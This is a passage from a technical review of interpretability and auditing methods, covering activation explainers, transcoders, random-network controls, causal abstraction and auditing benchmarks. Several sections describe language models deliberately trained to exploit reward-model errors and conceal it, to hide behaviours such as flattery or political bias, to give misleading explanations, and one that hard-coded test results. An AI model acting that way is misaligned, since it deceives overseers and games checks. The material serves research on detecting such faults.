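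The weaker conclusion is still valuable. Someone deciding how far to trust a safety test would want to know that the model's internal state differs between tests and real use, even without knowing what to call the difference. They would then need to find out whether the difference changes the model's behaviour, which they cannot learn from the descriptions alone.

### Telling a true account from a near miss

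Reading for themes works only if the theme is enough to answer the question. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, then made altered versions by changing one or two claims. Monitors had to rank the true account above the altered ones. Each monitor's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, where 0% means it did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking.

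The descriptions were good for identifying what the model was reading but poor for telling a true account from a false one on the same theme. Monitors using the Qwen explainer scored between 58% and 74% when they only had to pick out the right conversation. When the alternatives were near misses about the same conversation, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model scored between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself.

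People who can read the conversation don't need a description of its contents, so Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions could reveal something the conversation doesn't show, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined the correct answer to this question by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in both models' activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading the descriptions recovered little of the information.

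These models are fairly small, and explainers for larger ones may do better. But given this result, an auditor who finds no mention of a hint or a hidden aim in an explanation cannot conclude that it played no part in the answer, even if the activation contains the evidence.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting what identifies a state separately from claims about what it does, and marking those claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervening in the model. They would also use the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for uncheckable ones. For the released explainers, the figures from Lek and colleagues would put that minimum above 75%. Nobody knows whether the two rates are related this way, but assuming they are is a sensible default for an audit.

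They suggest a fairly easy way to begin testing. A researcher edits one claim in the text about what the state does, then runs the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation does not change, the reconstruction score does not support that claim. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Since steering worked only about half the time in the rabbit example, a failed test would not show that the claim was false.

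Dingeto instead changes the model under study. Extra training keeps chosen information easy for a simple probe to read, so researchers can check a description against the probe. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that edits descriptions to state falsehoods while keeping the reconstruction score high. The adversary avoided about 87% of the loss in score that its false claims would otherwise have caused. A probe on the specially trained model still separated false claims from true ones, scoring 0.95 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on an ordinary model scored 0.51.

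This is much better protection than the score provides, but Dingeto tested it only on small models. It also covers only information that the developers chose in advance, so it would not help an auditor looking for a motive that nobody had thought to include.

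## Can tests on a model's internal parts confirm a mechanism it does not use?

Steering Claude with an edited description is one form of intervention test. Researchers use an explanation to predict how changing a particular part of the model will affect its output, then make the change and check the result. This is harder to pass than a test based on reconstruction scores, because a false explanation should eventually lead to a wrong prediction. But related tests have also appeared to confirm mechanisms in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

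### The Dallas test

Lindsey and colleagues tested their diagram of how Claude gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" by suppressing one group of features at a time. If Claude first works out the state and then its capital, each suppression should disturb only the steps that depend on it:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital. Claude then named the capitals of other states.
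- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for saying a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The swap from "Texas" to "California" changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento". The team found the California features for this swap by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

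The swap is better evidence than a score the explanation was fitted to, for two reasons. The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, and nobody had trained the features to make Claude say "Sacramento". The answer also came from Claude itself, not the replacement model used to draw the diagram. Šekrst and Geld, who reject reconstruction as a test of explanation, accept the Dallas experiment as the best available standard. They reason that if the replacement misrepresented Claude's computation, it would tend to predict effects that Claude did not show.

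They add that this reduces the dependence on the replacement without removing it, because the features the team switched on and off still belong to the replacement. The swap shows that pushing Claude's activations in a "California" direction changes the answer as the diagram predicts, but not that the diagram includes everything that normally produces "Austin". The push might also work through a route Claude rarely uses, and a strong enough push makes this more likely. Lindsey and colleagues report that some swaps needed a stronger push, particularly when the new place wasn't a US state.

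Lindsey and colleagues hold Claude's activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the diagram whether or not the diagram is correct. They therefore put most weight on changes in Claude's final answer.

### Replacements that take a different route

The replacement model consists of transcoders, networks that read what goes into a layer and predict what comes out, using only a few active features at a time. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can predict the right output by a method the original network does not use. In its example, the original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list. One repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5% of the transcoder's training examples. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list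 and reproduced it. The output was correct, but the original network does not treat that list differently from any other.

The training encourages this because it rewards the transcoder for using few features, and one memorised feature can replace three. Olah could largely remove the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the original does. He describes the work as very preliminary.

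*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the kind of transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used, in which a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The answer is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The network's first layer computes what the two XORs need, and its second layer combines the results. The transcoder matched the network on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with four of them recognising the four inputs for which the answer is true. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original network stopped it from computing the answer, so the network did use the step that the transcoder skipped.

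The transcoder skips the step because its training penalises active features but adds almost no penalty when an active feature also contributes to later layers. An earlier blog version of the work found signs of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas transcoders confined to single layers spread their features evenly. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true mechanism in GPT-2.

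A commenter on the blog post objected that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two networks could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, and that an explanation should identify which method a network uses. This is the earlier disagreement over whether faithfulness concerns behaviour or mechanism. Either way, intervening on the original network reveals the skipped step here, while comparing outputs does not, because they agree perfectly.

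A bias towards skipping steps casts some doubt on the diagram's shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", since part of that shortcut could come from the replacement rather than from Claude. It gives no reason to doubt the Texas step, which the replacement found despite the bias.

### Sensible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found places in the brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. This problem is easy to check for in neural networks, because anyone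 can replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight parts of an image. In one test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels, so there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

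Some of the maps hardly depended on the model. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), one method's map of a bird photograph kept showing the bird's outline however many of the model's layers were random. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Many produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that classified digits no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which finds outlines without any model or training data. These maps are plausible because a bird's outline looks like a good reason to call something a bird, but an engineer could not use them to find out what had gone wrong in a model.

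The same control has since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, a popular way of breaking a language model's activations into readable parts. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up fixed directions from a large dictionary that it learns during training:

rebuilt activation = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction in this activation. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero. For an activation of 1,000 numbers, the dictionary might contain 64,000 directions, with at most 32 in use at once. Individual neurons usually take part in representing many concepts, so researchers hope each direction will stand for just one. Training rewards only rebuilding the activation accurately from few directions, so the directions come without names. A language model usually names each direction by reading passages in which that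 direction is active and describing what the passages have in common.

Researchers can score a name by giving a language model the name and passages with certain words marked, then having it identify which markings fit the name.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 directions from each autoencoder. They compared five versions of each model:

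- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers for a word each time the word appeared

In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations roughly as well for random networks as for trained ones.

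The control suggests why. In a random network, the same word still produces similar numbers each time it appears, and a direction can detect those numbers. Heap and colleagues found that directions from random networks usually responded to only one or a few words, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected for more abstract concepts. The naming score did not reflect this difference between random and trained networks.

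A name such as "the word Tuesday" may be true of a direction in a random network, but its high score isn't evidence that the network has learned something. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite work on chess games in which trained networks yielded considerably more meaningful structure. Their result concerns what average scores can show and doesn't settle whether the directions are useful in practice.

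### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to a number of randomised copies, and then compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means that a random network would rarely score as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random copies scores as well, p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't need hundreds of copies.

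The paper applies the test to probes. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Beating a guess is therefore weak evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, because random layers let much of the information in the words pass through. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and the advantage over random copies did grow in later layers.

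Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variance. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model does seem to learn something about geography. But most of what a probe finds in a late layer was already in the embeddings, and anyone who compared the probe with guessing would have attributed all of it to the model's processing.

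The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography experiment, isolates what the later layers add, while randomising everything tests whether training made any difference.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even if a mechanism passes a comparison with random networks, other mechanisms may explain the behaviour equally well. Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small part of the network that can reproduce the behaviour with the rest switched off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

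| Parts kept in the circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the first three rows are identical, so three circuits explain the behaviour perfectly. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when collecting more of the same evidence can't narrow it to one answer. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. But if we also force A or B to 1, only the circuit with both parts matches the whole network in every column.

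In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute XOR. It was small enough for the team to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. This also gave several answers, because the gate depends on which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. With a threshold of 0.2, the neuron computes OR, and with a threshold of 0.6, it computes AND. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

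The team also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other passed the intervention test perfectly.

These totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ, since two circuits are counted separately even if they differ in only one connection. But other networks had the same problem. When the team trained many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 for the smallest to 910,000 for the largest. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

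Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so it is unclear how far these results apply to them. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Large models also contain redundant parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on a "hydra effect" in language models, in which other parts compensate when researchers remove one that seems important.

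### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

The test that found those 159 places comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test can become trivial to pass.

One of their tasks uses short stories in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should say that it goes to Juana. A possible algorithm first records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model uses it, researchers follow these steps:

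1. Run the model on the story about Juana and Kristi, where the giver was named second.
2. Run it on another story, where the giver was named first.
3. Copy the part of the activation that supposedly records the giver's position from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted answer. The swap from Texas to California is broadly similar.

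The information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers convert the activation into another form, swap some of the numbers there and convert it back. They train the conversion, called an alignment map, to make the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. This fits the map to the same kind of result that researchers later report as confirmation, so the test loses much of the independence that made the Dallas experiment convincing.

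Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activation but can't do much computation. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, and under some fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always leave different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The map can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. A perfect match can therefore come from the map carrying out the algorithm, even if the network doesn't.

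Their experiments go further than the proof by including networks that can't do the task. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

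The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, including the flexible one. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the flexible map was too small.

A possible solution is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. In the equality task, two algorithms matched the network's early layers well with a linear map, but matched the third layer much worse. A flexible map restored the match. Either the third layer held the information in a more complicated form, or the flexible map was performing the computation itself, and the accuracy is the same in both cases. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation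 dilemma and don't claim to have solved it.

### What the remedies rule out

These failures have different causes, so no single control deals with them all:

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with random networks | Explanations that come from the input or the architecture | Rival explanations of what the trained network learned |
| Testing rival explanations with further interventions | Rivals that predict a different result | Rivals that nobody thought of, or that no available intervention separates |
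| Reporting uncertainty and every explanation that fits | Presenting one of many equally good explanations as the only one | Which of them is right |
| Limiting the alignment map | Matches that the map produces by itself | Information stored in a form that the limited map can't read |

Further interventions worked well in the network with two copies of X because its designers knew where the copies were. In a large model, a second route may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't yet know how to find an intervention that would reveal it.

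The uncertainty in a score includes the effect of choices that researchers might have made differently, which a single score without a range hides. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and found that their scores depended heavily on how researchers switched off the rest of the model. When tested more precisely, two of the circuits were much less faithful than reported.

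*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. The paper admits that researchers can still choose a task on which their favoured explanation does best, though readers can then see the choice. Researchers can abuse the controls in a similar way, for instance by trying many probes and publishing only the one with the widest lead over random networks.

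### Could several explanations be right?

Some researchers would reply that a network need not have one correct explanation. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. If the purpose of an explanation is to help people predict or control a model, two explanations that do so equally well may both be acceptable.

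In a dispute over alignment maps, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the resulting explanation still predicted and controlled the model. Both points can be true, because an explanation can help people predict and control a model without describing how it normally works.

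The reply is convincing for explanations at different levels of detail. "Claude finds the state and then its capital" is compatible with a list of the neurons involved. The reply is less convincing for the network with two copies of X. "A carries the signal" and "B carries the signal" both predict every ordinary output, but they predict different results when somebody removes A. A better explanation is that either part is enough. The first two seemed to coexist only because nobody had run the one further intervention that would have revealed this.

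How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's ordinary outputs can rely on either circuit. An engineer who deletes A to stop an unwanted behaviour will see the behaviour continue and can look for another cause. But an auditor might find one circuit for a dangerous behaviour, confirm it by intervention and remove it, while a second circuit operates only in situations the auditor didn't test. The model would then still be dangerous, even though the auditor's explanation of the first circuit was accurate.

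## Do explanations help predict behaviour and find hidden faults?

Two other kinds of test, like Zhou and Shah's test with planted words, hide the answer from the explainer. In a prediction test, a forecaster uses an explanation to predict how a model will behave when its input changes. In an audit, an auditor uses an explanation to find a fault that researchers have planted in the model. Both tests need a black-box baseline, because the forecaster or auditor might do just as well with only the model's inputs and outputs.

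### Forecasting the effect of an edit

An animation script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses explaining the script. After researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names seem to have caused the mistake.

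Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected thousands of such cases with an automated pipeline called CHIVE:

1. The pipeline runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for measuring how often it occurs.
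3. Claude then investigates the cause. It edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and records how far the rate has moved, usually for 10 to 15 different edits.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept a claim as true only if the rate had moved by at least 50 points, and as false only if it had moved by 15 or less. Renaming the parameters moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script moved it by about 6 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that Claude had thought worth trying. The labels are based on measured responses,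 so they can be correct even if Claude's theory about the cause is wrong.

### What the tools added

A forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had no other information. In each of the others it could also consult one tool up to five times. The tools were a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Karvonen and colleagues chose these three because auditors had used them successfully before.

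The score is the chance that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasting gives 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, three forecasters scored as follows:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
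| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any forecaster's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings to try to improve performance on the test.

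The tools changed the forecasts, sometimes for the better. In one case where a forecast got worse, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Because xQc is one, the forecaster concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and it lowered its probability for a true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

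Descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The forecaster consulted a description stating that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker signs of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the conversation-only forecast raised its score by only 0.001. Denamganaï's monitors had a similar problem, since the descriptions never mentioned the hints that had changed a model's answers.

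Activations may not contain the causal connection, or they may contain it but current tools fail to express it. Nobody knows the highest score a forecaster could reach, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that the forecasts have no practical use, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result. They treat the test as a proxy for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what it did. Failure on the test is evidence, though not conclusive, that the tools would fail on those questions too.

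The test has to exclude methods that intervene on the model, because an intervention comes close to running the experiment. This leaves out findings like those of Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They told two models that the author of a moral dilemma was in the wrong. The suggestion changed the models' answers, but only 4 of the 500 Gemma-4-E4B responses they searched acknowledged it. They then copied activations between runs with and without the suggestion, and traced a substantial part of its influence to the question at the end of the prompt and to filler such as line breaks.

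To find these places, they had trained a small network to edit activations so that the model would respond as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. When they trained the network to match the model's outputs, it recovered 47.8% of the difference that the suggestion made to the other model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. Training it to match the activations instead made it reproduce them better, but it recovered only 20.4% of the difference. This is another reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as evidence about behaviour.

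### Training models on the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from Claude's investigations, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself.

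They then tested both models on hints, which had played no part in the training. In half the cases the hint had changed the model's answer, so a model that always says yes gets 50%. The accuracies below follow from the error rates in the paper:

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, given the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 87% | 78% |
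| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training raised every score and transferred more broadly than it did for Cheah and colleagues, perhaps because it covered thousands of behaviours instead of one kind of inserted text. On new conversations, including some from an automated safety-testing tool, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8.

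The models could have improved by learning about their own internal states or just by learning how they tend to behave. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen on the data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there is no sign that the training gave either model special access to its own workings. An earlier study did find such access in the same pair of models, but only for hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that broader tasks may need more data before it appears.

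Training the models to write out explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confidently worded, specific and often wrong. Strong forecasters could do better by reading only the conversation.

### When asking the model is enough

In an audit of a planted fault, the model may reveal the fault when asked. An auditor with access to the model's internals might then succeed just by asking, and the internal tool would get the credit. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark designed to control for it.

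The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, another third learned to give a confident explanation that cited only irrelevant facts, and the rest had no training in explanation. A model in the misleading group might base its decision on whether logging was switched off, but give the user's lack of authorisation as the reason.

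An auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help the best possible auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × extra information)

The extra information is what the tool's output reveals about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the model's own explanation and the new case already reveal. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, since √(½ × 0.02) = 0.1. The tool can't add any information if the model's explanation already reveals everything about the decision.

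The table gives accuracy on the new cases, as a percentage. The margins of error are about 2 points.

| Added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
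| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP refines the gradient. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as though the model were about to write its next word. Circuit tracing produced the diagram of the Dallas example.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the gradient and RelP improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools had no reliable effect. This is probably because RelP's scores depended mostly on whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule, while the logit lens's scores depended mainly on which fact it was, whether or not the model used it. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, the gradient had the worst comprehensiveness score of any real explainer, so a researcher choosing tools by that score might have discarded one of the two that helped here.

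A simple program with no access to the models' internal parts did about as well as the gradient, scoring 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns. It generated possible rules, kept those that fitted the ten examples and let them vote on each new case. Its design relied on the fact that every rule was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks. That was an unfair advantage, because an auditor of a real model wouldn't know what kind of rule to look for. Still, the result suggests that a good guess about the form of a rule can be as useful as access to the model's internal parts.

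### An audit of a misaligned model

Pando's rules are simple, whereas most real auditors would be looking for a hidden objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

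Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a misaligned variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The variant was first trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models; noticing a habit such as adding chocolate was not enough.

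Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The autoencoder greatly improved on a very low baseline, but at least 85% of the audits that used it still failed.

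When the auditor had access to the training data, whether the autoencoder helped depended on how much of the data the auditor could search. If it could search only the collection that contained the fabricated documents, it often found them almost immediately by typing "reward model", and the autoencoder gave no benefit. If it could search all the training data, the autoencoder did help, but the auditor did worse because it assumed that the fault came from later training and looked mainly there.

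Parts of the experiment's design favoured the autoencoder. The team trained it on a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explainers trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rule undervalued it. This seems reasonable, but it favoured tools that supply such evidence. Sparse autoencoders could have benefited from the same rule and choice of layer, but these autoencoders didn't help.

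The explainer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fabricated study. When it mentioned reward-model bias, the information might have come from those weights as well as from the activation it was describing. An auditor can accept this when looking only for the motive, but not when trying to determine what the activation contains.

### Why the audit and the forecasts disagree

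The natural language autoencoder helped auditors but not forecasters, and the two results are compatible. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves content in a model's activations that is unrelated to the prompt. If a user asks for an omelette recipe and the description mentions reward models, the auditor only has to notice the mismatch. The randomNum case has no such mismatch. The names "max" and "min" are plainly visible, and the hard part is working out whether they caused the mistake.

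This also makes the forecaster's baseline much stronger, because the conversation usually contains the cause of the behaviour. The misaligned model's conversations showed its odd habits, including one involving chocolate, but not what caused them. The descriptions therefore gave the auditor new information but mostly repeated what the forecaster could already read.

The two tasks also differ in that an auditor has to come up with a hypothesis, while a forecaster has to judge one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their method mainly for suggesting hypotheses, but even for this a black-box baseline does surprisingly well. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that the natural language autoencoder had helped to explain, including the unexpected replies in Russian and the couplet about the rabbit. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause,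 and asked for five guesses at it. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in all 10 for the Russian replies.

The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers and may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which guess is right. In the Russian case, though, the researchers identified the cause by searching the training data, and they could have started that search from a guess.

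### Competition from simpler methods

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of auditing tools. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

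With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied text fragments, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

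Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, except on a model biased against AI regulation. The auditor detected this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. But an activation oracle raised the count to 14, and two black-box tools raised it to 15.

An auditor can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, a failed audit doesn't prove that the explanation was bad.

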